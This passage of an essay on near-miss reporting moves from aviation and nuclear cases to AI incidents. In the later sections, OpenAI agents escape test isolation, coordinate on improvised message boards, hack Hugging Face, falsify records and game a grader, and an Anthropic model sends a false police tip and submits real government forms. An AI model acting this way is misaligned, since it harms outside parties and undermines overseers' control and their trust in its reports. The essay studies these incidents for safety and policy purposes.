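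The FAA had received warnings for years. The US Air Force questioned the rules on approach clearances in 1967, and TWA wrote to the FAA on 1 July 1970 that the situation was potentially disastrous. That December, the FAA told controllers in an internal notice to guard against misinterpretation, and said it would add this guidance to their handbooks. It cancelled the notice on 1 June 1971, and in 1974 the handbook still allowed a controller to clear TWA Flight 514 without giving an altitude. After the crash, FAA witnesses testified that they had not known pilots might misunderstand the clearance. The NTSB rejected this and named the FAA's failure to act as a contributing cause.

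Half an hour before the crash, another crew had received a similar clearance for runway 12. Its captain asked for the minimum altitude, accepted a radar-guided approach instead and landed safely. The FAA changed its procedures to have controllers give altitude limits with such clearances, but only after the accident.

### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

In the most common type of nuclear reactor, the water that cools the core has to stay under high pressure so that it does not boil. A tank of water and steam called the pressuriser controls the pressure, and a relief valve at the top opens if the pressure rises too far. In the 1970s, operators had no instrument that showed how much water covered the core. They judged it by the water level in the pressuriser, assuming that if the pressuriser had plenty of water, the core did too.

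This assumption failed on 24 September 1977 at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes how the sequence began. A false signal closed a valve that supplied water to a steam generator. The relief valve on the pressuriser opened nine times in quick succession and then stuck open. As steam escaped, the pressure fell and water elsewhere in the system began to boil. The bubbles pushed water up into the pressuriser, so the level there rose while the reactor was losing water.

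Emergency pumps had started automatically, but the operators saw the rising level and stopped them. About 20 minutes after the valve stuck, they closed a second valve in the same pipe and ended the leak. The reactor, which had been running at only 9% of full power, suffered no damage.

The Kemeny Commission, which investigated the Three Mile Island accident for President Carter, traced the warning through Babcock & Wilcox, the company that had designed both reactors. Joseph Kelly, an engineer the company had sent to Davis-Besse, wrote to colleagues on 1 November 1977 to suggest giving customers clearer guidance on when to stop the pumps. One colleague replied that the operators had responded correctly, considering their training. This was true, but the training needed to change because it taught operators never to let the pressuriser fill up.

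Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling, wrote a stronger memo on 9 February 1978. He warned that if the reactor had been at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered. He wanted operators to keep the pumps running until the temperature and pressure showed that the water was no longer close to boiling. In August, a manager in the department that dealt with customers asked another department whether this might overfill the system. The question was reasonable, but almost eight months later nobody had given a clear answer, and Babcock & Wilcox had not sent out the instructions.

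People outside the company had seen the danger too. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, had analysed how the pressuriser level could mislead operators, and his work reached Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC. In January 1978 an NRC official pointed out in an internal note that operators might stop the pumps by mistake, but the NRC did not pass this on to the plants. James Creswell, an NRC inspector who had worried about Davis-Besse for more than a year, took his concerns to two of the commissioners on 22 March 1979.

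Six days later, the relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, with the reactor close to full power. A control-room light went out, and the operators thought this meant the valve had closed, but the light showed only whether the valve was receiving a signal to open. The pressuriser level rose and the operators cut back the emergency pumps. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted. In Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, a writer who saw the television coverage that week recalls his disbelief that the plant's staff had not known about Davis-Besse.

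Dunn had carried out the first three steps almost perfectly. He had named the assumption and explained why a harmless event at 9% power could be a disaster at full power. But his memo went to people who could question it without having to decide anything. No one had set a deadline for the company to either warn its customers or explain why not, so one unanswered question was enough to stop the warning.

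### Reports that go to NASA

The FAA set up a reporting programme in May 1975, five months after the TWA crash. But the FAA also fines pilots and suspends their licences, and it recognised that this would discourage people from trusting the programme, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* by AOPA, an association of pilots and aircraft owners. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which does not enforce aviation rules, to run the programme. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976.

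Pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others in aviation can send reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, and an analyst may telephone the reporter to clarify details, which is an advantage over an anonymous system like United's. Staff then remove identifying details, return the part of the form with the reporter's name and destroy the original. NASA states that the system has never revealed a reporter's identity.

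The reporter also gets limited immunity. The FAA may still find that the person broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or a suspension if four conditions hold:

- the violation was not deliberate;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the time when they should have become aware of it.

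These conditions reward people for reporting an honest mistake quickly, while the report can still help others. They don't protect a pilot whose mistake ends in an accident.

The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. The total has passed 2.3 million, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), and NASA has sent out more than 8,150 alerts, or roughly one for every 280 reports. In 2023, it alerted the FAA to a problem with the holding pattern that aircraft circle in while they wait near a navigation beacon called Gipper. The FAA found that the pilots' chart and the controllers' chart showed different directions, and expected to have the charts corrected by 5 October. This was the same kind of error as at Dulles, where pilots and controllers understood one instruction in two ways, but here a report exposed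 the error before there was a collision.

However, NASA cannot order anyone to correct a problem, and its staff cannot study every report in depth. Some years ago, InvestigateWest reported that the staff fully processed only 20% of reports and that the system's funding had been flat since 1997. ASRS would probably have carried United's warning to TWA's pilots. It is less clear that the system would have changed the FAA's handbook, because the FAA already had the warnings from the Air Force and TWA and had not followed through on them.

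### Putting a number on a nuclear near miss

In 1978, before the Three Mile Island accident, a review group advised the NRC to analyse "potentially significant sequences and precursors" as they appeared. A precursor is an event that completes part of a path to an accident. After the accident, the NRC set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme to do this. The NRC still publishes a report on the programme every year, most recently the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

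Nuclear plants have to report certain events to the NRC. A contractor reads these reports, fully reviewing 100 to 200 a year, and sets aside about 85% of them. NRC analysts examine the rest using a computer model of the plant involved, which includes the ways its core could be damaged and the probability that each pump, valve, generator or human action will fail. The calculation depends on whether the plant had to respond to an event, such as a loss of electricity, or only had a broken piece of equipment.

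If something happened, the analysts fix the failures that occurred at a probability of 1 and leave everything else at its usual probability. They then add up all the ways in which the event could have continued to core damage:

P(core damage | event) = Σ (product of the probabilities of the remaining failures)

with one term for each path. The NRC calls this the conditional core damage probability.

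On 6 February 1996, the Catawba 2 reactor in South Carolina lost its outside electricity when a transformer shorted out during a storm. Reactors need electricity for cooling even after they shut down. Both emergency diesel generators started, but a breaker failed to close, so one of them could not supply its half of the plant for 2 hours and 25 minutes. The outside supply and that generator therefore count as failed, with a probability of 1. Suppose the other generator had a 4% chance of failing before anyone restored power, and that the remaining means of cooling would then have failed 5% of the time. The probability of core damage along this path would be

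1 × 1 × 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.002

The 4% and 5% are invented to show the arithmetic, and the real model adds up many paths, but the NRC also estimated 0.002 for the event. About one in 500 such events would be expected to end in core damage.

If equipment was broken but nothing called on it, the analysts calculate how much the risk of core damage rose during the time it was out of action. In 2024, the NRC counted as a precursor a diesel generator at Susquehanna in Pennsylvania that had been inoperable for 96 days. Suppose its loss raised the risk of core damage by 1 in 100,000 per year. The increase over the whole period would be

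10⁻⁵ × 96 / 365 ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻⁶

The NRC's threshold for a precursor of this kind is one in a million (10⁻⁶), so this one would qualify. The threshold can be higher for an event like Catawba's, because the NRC also compares the event with a permanent loss of normal cooling at the same plant. The NRC must report any event of 10⁻³ or more to Congress as a "significant precursor".

This method can find near misses that nobody noticed at the time. The NRC gives the example of a generator that fails its monthly test because of a fault dating back to the previous test. If the plant's other generator was out for five days of maintenance during that month, the plant had no working generator for those five days, although its staff believed it had one.

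The probabilities depend on the accuracy of the model and are hard to check. The NRC's estimates for the significant precursors between June 1973 and the Three Mile Island accident add up to about 0.9, which means about one core damage accident would be expected in that time, and one happened. The agreement is encouraging but is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate, since a single accident would also fit a total of 0.3 or 3, and two events contribute most of the 0.9. Most of the models still omit fires and floods inside the plant, so analysts have to consider these separately.

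Ranking events by probability can also hide the most useful ones. The NRC puts the 1977 relief valve event at Davis-Besse at 10⁻³, just high enough to be significant. More than 20 other events from before the Three Mile Island accident have higher estimates, including a fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama, at 0.4, but none gave a clearer warning of the accident. The estimate measures how much danger the plant was in that day. Dunn's memo was important because other plants, some of them at full power, also relied on the assumption that had failed. A team that ranks its near misses should therefore record both how close each one came to harm and how many other systems depend on the same assumption.

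### Why a near miss can look like proof of safety

United's crew realised they had nearly hit a mountain. After a near miss, people often conclude instead that the system is robust because nothing bad happened.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked participants, some of whom worked at NASA, to judge a manager who had made questionable decisions on a spacecraft project. The decisions were the same in every version, but the mission succeeded in one, failed in another, and in a third survived a serious problem only by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and well above the one whose mission failed. In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm that might wreck it. Those who knew that earlier rovers had come through such storms were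 more willing to drive on, although everyone was given the same risk figures.

These were written scenarios, with no real spacecraft at risk. In later experiments, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin (2012) found that people became more cautious when the description of a near miss emphasised how close it came to disaster rather than the fact that no disaster occurred. Whoever writes the report can therefore reduce the bias simply by describing the harm that almost followed.

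A safe outcome is some evidence of safety, but usually very little. Suppose an engineer thinks it equally likely that a safety assumption is true or false. If it is true, a certain kind of damage appears on 2% of flights and is harmless. If it is false, the damage appears on 30% of flights, and one damaged flight in ten ends in disaster. A flight now returns safely, with the damage. An engineer who records only the safe return lowers the probability that the assumption is false from 50% to

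0.97 / (0.97 + 1) ≈ 49%

An engineer who also records the damage raises it to

(0.30 × 0.9) / (0.30 × 0.9 + 0.02) ≈ 93%

The two engineers have watched the same flight, and one of them is reassured by it.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how something similar happened at NASA over several years in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle's two booster rockets consisted of segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint. The designers assumed that hot gas would never reach the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They analysed the damage, calculated that a ring could lose much more material and still seal, and noted that the second ring would take over if the first failed. They found more erosion after later flights, and in some joints gas had got past the first ring. Each time, the engineers compared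 the damage with what they had already accepted. On 28 January 1986, after a very cold night, a joint failed and *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven.

Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. She argued that the engineers and managers were mostly following NASA's rules and did not think they were gambling with lives. Other accounts put more weight on pressure to keep to the launch schedule, and on the night before the launch, when managers at the company that made the boosters overruled their engineers' advice not to launch. The two explanations are compatible, because years of accepted damage had made the engineers' objection harder to defend.

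NASA had noted that one ring had eroded by only a third of its radius, and had described this as a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, objected that the design did not allow for any erosion, so erosion of any depth showed that the engineers did not understand the joint. NASA's staff had noticed the erosion and measured it carefully, but then relaxed their standard for what was acceptable instead of changing the joint.

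### Heinrich's triangle

Many safety programmes collect reports of minor events in the belief that these predict major ones. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company and wrote in 1931 that for every accident that causes a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. Safety managers drew these ratios as a triangle and concluded that preventing minor events at the bottom would prevent a proportionate number of major ones at the top.

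The ratio has little support. Later critics, including the safety specialist Fred Manuele, could not find the records Heinrich had based it on. Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998) found that in the Finnish construction industry, fatal accidents tended to be more frequent when other accidents were less frequent. Barnett and Wang (2000) found no sign that American airlines with more minor incidents had more passenger deaths. If anything, they had fewer. Before the 2005 explosion that killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery, managers had taken a falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that the plant was safe.

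Near misses can still help prevent serious accidents when the two share causes. A refinery can halve slips on stairs without making an explosion any less likely, because slips and explosions have different causes. But when Wright and van der Schaaf (2004) compared events on British railways, they found broadly similar causes behind near misses and more serious accidents. This claim is weaker than a fixed ratio, and more plausible. The United flight was a good predictor of the TWA crash because it followed the same path and lacked only the impact. A team should therefore ask whether each minor event could have led to serious harm, and spend little time on those that could not, however many there are.

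### What a biased sample can prove

Voluntary reports do not show how often anything happens. In February 2026, airline and air taxi pilots sent ASRS 4,695 reports and mechanics sent 260, but this does not mean that mechanics make fewer mistakes. The yearly total fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. Immunity also distorts the sample, because people have most reason to report when they think they have broken a rule. The number of reports may rise because flying has become more dangerous, because there are more flights, or because people trust the reporting system more.

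Leaving out the uneventful cases can hide a cause. On the night before the *Challenger* launch, the engineers who wanted to delay it argued that cold made the O-rings less reliable. The flights with damaged rings seemed to show no clear pattern, since damage had occurred on warm days too. But the commission later looked at all 24 flights for which it had data. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the probability that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest is

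C(20, 3) / C(24, 7) = 1,140 / 346,104 ≈ 0.3%

The pattern appears only when flights without damage are included. Learning causes or rates from near misses therefore requires records of normal operation for comparison, which a voluntary reporting system does not collect.

The bias matters much less for finding a specification error, because one harmful behaviour that the specification permits is enough to establish the error, and a single well-described event can reveal it. United's report showed that a competent crew could misunderstand an approach clearance, which was reason enough to change the wording even though the report didn't show how often pilots made that mistake.

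### Whether reporting prevents accidents

NASA concedes that the number of accidents its system has prevented is "unknowable". Fatal accidents are too rare for a simple comparison. Suppose a country has four in an average decade, and a new reporting system halves the rate. The next decade might bring two. But even if the system had no effect at all, the probability of two or fewer would be

e⁻⁴ (1 + 4 + 4²/2) ≈ 0.24

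so the improvement could easily be luck. Several decades of data would reduce this problem and create another, because so much else would have changed in the meantime. The TWA crash led to ASRS, but also to a requirement for airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. The FAA credits that device and its successor with helping to cut the rate of crashes into terrain from one in three million flights to less than one in 20 million. No one can say how much of that fall belongs to better reporting.

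The nuclear record is similar. The NRC's list of significant precursors, updated in July 2024, has none after 2002, whereas the 1970s had several in most years. American reactors have almost certainly become safer, but their operators also changed their training, equipment and management after Three Mile Island, and the NRC has changed its models. The last event on the list was at Davis-Besse, where leaking coolant had damaged the lid of the reactor vessel. Seven of the listed events occurred at that plant, so a long record of analysed near misses did not by itself prevent another.

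Individual changes are easier to trace. NASA says that reports to ASRS contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars airline crews from non-essential conversation and tasks during critical phases of flight. To check whether a reporting system works, someone could sample its alerts and see how many led to a corrected chart, rule or design, and how long each correction took. This would have exposed the notice that the FAA cancelled in 1971 and the memo that Babcock & Wilcox left unanswered, though it would not show how many lives were saved.

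## Reporting near misses in AI development

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had designed the tests assuming that the models could not reach each other or the internet. Its staff had seen evidence against both parts of that assumption weeks earlier, just as United had learned that a crew could misunderstand the clearance at Dulles. OpenAI has since changed how it handles such warnings, and governments are working out which warnings developers should have to report.

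### Two months of warnings

The models were working as agents, meaning each one took a series of actions on a computer until it finished its task or ran out of time. OpenAI trains and tests agents on virtual computers that are supposed to be cut off from everything else, although it allows internet access or teamwork for some tasks. The main dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report published with it.

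- On 12 May, during training, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking other agents for it. The next day, other agents began finding such notes and writing their own.
- On 26 May, agents whose tasks did not allow internet access obtained it anyway. At about the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the notes, and saw some of the forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security alert led responders to agents in ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit flaws in software. The responders worked out that these agents were using an internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
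- On 4 July, the agents' activity put that service out of action. The next day OpenAI opened a security incident. It withdrew the agents' credentials, blocked the weakness it knew about and rebuilt the service.
- On 7 July, cybersecurity tests resumed. By the end of the next day, agents had internet access and a new message board.
- On 11 July, agents broke into Hugging Face. By 13 July they had run code on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.
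- On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems led staff to the agents. A day later they connected the agents with the break-in.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the intruders had affected OpenAI's data.

### Why the warnings did not stop the tests

The near misses were the events of May and June, not the break-in, which harmed another company. In those months, agents left their assigned limits but, as far as OpenAI has found, did no serious damage outside the company. OpenAI's staff noticed this at least twice before the outage but did not treat it as evidence that the assumption of isolation was false.

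OpenAI handled the outage as a security fault. Security teams normally find the weakness an intruder used and close it. That repaired the service, but the assumption that mattered was that agents cannot reach each other or the internet, and closing one route does not make that true again. The repair also wiped the message board, which removed the clearest evidence against that assumption from the running system just before the tests restarted.

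OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board, or did not see why communication between agents mattered. But one team at the company had seen the behaviour in May, and the responders on 27 June had described the board correctly. The information did not reach the people who could have kept the tests from resuming. Similarly, Boeing's chief project engineer approved MCAS without hearing about the slow test pilot.

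OpenAI says the behaviour did not fit its existing categories. A security incident usually has an outside attacker, and a safety incident usually involves a model's answers to users. Here the model was the intruder, and understanding its behaviour took people from several specialist teams. In August, OpenAI was writing clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart, which implies that it did not have clear answers to those questions in May.

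The first signs look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. A note asking for a file is harmless, and large training runs produce a lot of odd behaviour. The note would have ranked near the bottom by the damage it did, but much higher by the number of systems that relied on the same assumption, since OpenAI relied on isolation in most of its training and testing. The decision of 27 June is harder to excuse, because by then agents had gained administrator access to the internal service, and the responders knew that agents in a hacking test were working together.

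### The monitors that did not cover these tests

OpenAI already had programs that scanned its models' chains of thought for misbehaviour. They covered many of its main training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but not the ExploitGym tests. According to OpenAI's technical report, monitoring had concentrated on coding work rather than research.

OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards on purpose. ExploitGym measures the most a model can do, and a filter that blocks hacking would spoil the measurement. That is a good reason to remove a filter, but it does not apply to a monitor that only reads the chain of thought and alerts a person, which does not affect the model's score. Staff may have thought that isolated agents needed no watching. If so, OpenAI lost two layers of protection because of one false assumption.

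OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the agents had set up their new message board by 8 July and wrote openly about what they were doing. But the estimate is probably too favourable, because OpenAI improved the monitors during its investigation using what it had learned about this incident, then judged them on the same incident. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and nobody acted on the one on 27 June. Later models may also be harder to read. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found a substantial decline in how much the chain of thought of its newer model, Astra, can reveal about potential misbehaviour.

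### METR's investigation

OpenAI let outside researchers examine what the agents had done. Two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 records of individual agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

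The two accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI emphasizes cheating, and says the agents were searching online for solutions to their tasks. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they held back because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI also describes the agents' mistaken belief, and the two accounts are compatible. But they suggest different fixes, since hiding the solutions better would not have stopped agents who already had them.

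METR's report does not check OpenAI's account of the missed warnings, so OpenAI is the only source for who knew what, and when. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the investigators read date from 7 July or later. The agreed scope excluded the events of May, the quality of the safeguards and OpenAI's own response. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not try to confirm it. Several researchers told METR that the models had been improvising message boards since at least May, but that does not establish when anyone at OpenAI realised it.

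METR discloses that it took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. The researchers also write that they knew a report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their drafting choices, though they stand by their conclusions. The NTSB, by contrast, could criticise the FAA over the TWA crash without needing its goodwill.

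### How OpenAI now pauses tests and discloses incidents

OpenAI's new rule for pausing reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June the test continued because nobody had shown that it had to stop. Now, when on-call staff receive one of the most severe alerts, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI has in effect decided that a needless pause does much less harm than a missed break-in. It also now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, uses tools in training or testing.

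Half an hour can be short enough if monitors recognise the preparations for an attack, but it is too long if they recognise only the attack itself. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, so the response takes about an hour in total if staff then use the full half hour to decide. That is plenty of time if the alert comes a day before the breach. But on 11 July, only three minutes passed between an agent uploading a file to Hugging Face and the first leak of confidential data from its servers. OpenAI is working on tools that would end a test automatically if nobody answers.

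The rule also covers only the most severe alerts, and the note of 12 May might not have produced one. OpenAI's planned list of escalation triggers includes unauthorised coordination between agents, which would cover the note.

OpenAI uses a separate process to decide what to tell the public, which Fried and Sabin (2026) describe in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*. Any employee may flag a suspected case of misbehaviour by a model, and safety and alignment teams review it. OpenAI says it will publish a case within six business days if it is ready, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, typically those that involve other organisations, take longer and have no fixed limit, although OpenAI may publish an early notice. Employees who think the reviewers were wrong to keep a case private can take it to senior leadership.

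OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* announced the process on 16 September 2026, together with six cases. In one, models had used the internal message board to exchange requests and answers during training. In another, a model asked for company earnings searched public code for other people's access keys, then made up the earnings when it could not get the real figures. OpenAI says the six cases came from the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest to October 2025. If they are right, that case was about 11 months old when OpenAI announced it.

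Any employee can now file a report, so a researcher no longer needs a manager to agree that something odd is worth reporting, as was the case in May. In other respects the process is weaker than the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots report to NASA, which neither employs them nor enforces the rules, whereas OpenAI's staff report to their employer and can appeal no further than its leadership. The longest delays also apply to cases involving other organisations, which outsiders most need to know about.

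### Anthropic's unintended actions

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published its own report on unintended actions its models had taken. The case that drew most attention began on 18 July, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), when the company had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. Claude wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

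Anthropic's instructions barred Claude from logging in or opening accounts, buying anything, giving personal details and sending anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", which is how Claude sent the tip. Whoever wrote the list seems to have thought of the ways a web page can cost money or expose data, but not of a page where a few false sentences could mislead detectives. A check of Claude's actions against the list could easily have passed the tip. No detective followed it up because the police's filter, a safeguard Anthropic had not planned and did not control, marked it as spam.

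Another case involved a false assumption about the test environment. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, but the copy failed to load, and the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed. The designers had evidently not set a rule for a missing practice form, and an obvious one would have been for the model to stop.

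Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access in all its internal tests until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. OpenAI took the opposite approach in early July, when it decided to repair one weakness and resume. Anthropic's choice makes its tests somewhat less realistic, because models that will work on the internet are harder to test without access to it.

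The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that US authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident. Most of that time passed before Anthropic detected the tip in late September, about ten weeks after Claude sent it. Anthropic told the police in early October. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took eight days to detect the agents and one more to tell the victim. In both cases, better monitoring could have shortened the delay much more than faster reporting after detection.

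### What California, New York and the EU require

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The definition covers four situations:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
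- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

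State officials said that the Hugging Face incident did not meet the threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from an AI governance research group. This is probably because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, so deception was the only part of the definition that the incident might have met. Some agents did falsify records of their own actions. METR found this in about 7% of the records it examined, always on a small scale. OpenAI found that the agents were trying to fool the automated grader, with little sign that they were trying to fool people. A regulator could argue either way about whether this counts as deception, but to find that the incident met the threshold, it would also have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

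The threshold makes sense for a law about catastrophes, but it is too high for finding specification errors because it excludes almost every event that could warn of a catastrophe. A comparable rule in aviation would have required a report on TWA Flight 514 but not on the United flight six weeks earlier.

New York's RAISE Act gives developers less time to report, 72 hours after they determine that an incident has occurred. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, explain that the law also requires safety protocols, testing and regular audits, and creates an agency called DIGIT to monitor incidents and enforce the law. They see two gaps. The law covers models based on the money and computing power spent on training them, so it can miss a cheaper model that somebody has given tools and a lot of freedom. And when a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone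 to run, it usually cannot see what happens afterwards, so the people running the model would have to report too. They also say that the law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a code of practice that OpenAI has signed sets the deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI notified the EU about Hugging Face, but GovAI points out that EU rules do not require an independent investigation or require developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the code's deadlines cover security breaches and serious harm, and that the messages OpenAI's agents left on a German wiki fit neither category cleanly. Tyler Johnston, founder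 of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that the transparency laws passed in the US so far would not cover such events either.

All these deadlines start when the developer becomes aware of an incident, so none would have shortened the ten weeks in which Anthropic did not know about the police tip. A company that monitors less also learns of fewer incidents, and so has fewer to report.

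### Near misses in the US guidance and GovAI's proposals

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published guidance with a much lower threshold, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. It sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents, which it calls "super intelligence", the US administration's term. It defines a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures" its operator uses to limit the task or keep people in charge. Hoefer explains that the event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

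These definitions would have changed how OpenAI's spring events were recorded. On 8 May, an agent with an impossible task tried to get past its limits and failed, which is a near miss. On 26 May, agents obtained forbidden internet access, which is an incident. The word "implicit" also matters for the police tip, because Anthropic's written instructions did not forbid sending forms, but false murder tips were clearly outside the task. A definition limited to written rules would miss events like this, which show that the rules are incomplete.

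NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to collect evidence, verify containment before restarting agents, and notify the people affected and the government. OpenAI needed to verify containment between 5 and 7 July. The guidance is voluntary, but the White House has said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and has asked an official to design a disclosure process, so a firmer requirement may follow.

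GovAI's brief recommends a legal duty to report near misses, as well as events during training, testing and internal use. It would require independent investigations of serious cases, including serious near misses. Developers would have to preserve specified data, make plans to fix what went wrong, and accept checks that they had carried out those plans. United, the FAA and Babcock & Wilcox failed because they had no one to confirm that a warning had changed anything, and these checks would fill that gap.

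A near-miss rule could easily require too many reports. During the July tests, agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on one board in under a week, and a law that required a report for each attempt to get past a limit would overwhelm the regulator. One report for each assumption that turned out to be false would be more useful. Under that rule, OpenAI would have filed a report in May saying that its agents could reach each other and the internet, and listing every test that relied on the assumption that they could not.

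Independent investigation needs time and access. The Decoder reports that METR proposes investigators examine, among other things, whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned repairs would address the cause. METR thinks a full inquiry could take weeks or months. METR's own investigation took six days on site and did not examine either question.

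GovAI also suggests trying a "safe harbour", which would give developers some legal protection in return for early and candid reports. Hoefer explains that lawyers will otherwise press for vague reports, because a good report states what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, and a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. The objection is that a company could use the protection to escape responsibility for harm it should have prevented, and the sums at stake are far larger than a pilot's fine.

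The immunity for reports to NASA limits this risk because it does not cover accidents or deliberate violations. A similar rule for AI could protect a company that promptly reports an event that harmed nobody outside the company, and withdraw the protection if the company ignored its own warning. OpenAI would then have had a reason to report in May, and would have had no protection in July if it had not reported.

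### Weak controls or a problem in the models

People who have studied these incidents disagree about what went wrong. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented a lot of them. There is good evidence for this. OpenAI gave its agents shared credentials for the internal service, and the first message board in May required only an unexpected use of access the agents already had. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces three earlier incidents, in which Claude models entered real computer systems, to a set-up mistake in another company's test environment that left internet access open. An engineer who takes this view would separate the agents properly, monitor the network and expect the incidents to stop.

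The other reading is that the models tend to go beyond their task, and that controls only contain this tendency. One of METR's investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot". Training seems to have strengthened the tendency. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model and found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system became more frequent as training went on, and that some earned rewards. Several agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, but carried on. Others running the same model on the same tests refused to take part, so the behaviour was not inevitable.

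Impossible tasks made it worse. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, or 22%, yet these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A task from the unsolved group was therefore about

(0.93 / 0.22) / (0.07 / 0.78) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as one from the rest. Some of the difference may reflect how many agents OpenAI assigned to each task and how long they worked. Even so, a test designer can act on it without settling the larger dispute, by removing tasks that cannot be solved or giving agents an acceptable way to stop.

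The events of early July are evidence against relying on repairs alone. OpenAI closed the route it knew about, and agents found another within about a day of the restart. The rebuilt service still had undiscovered flaws, so this was not a fair test of strong security. But it shows that an agent that keeps looking for a way out will test every part of the isolation, including parts the isolation's designers never thought to check.

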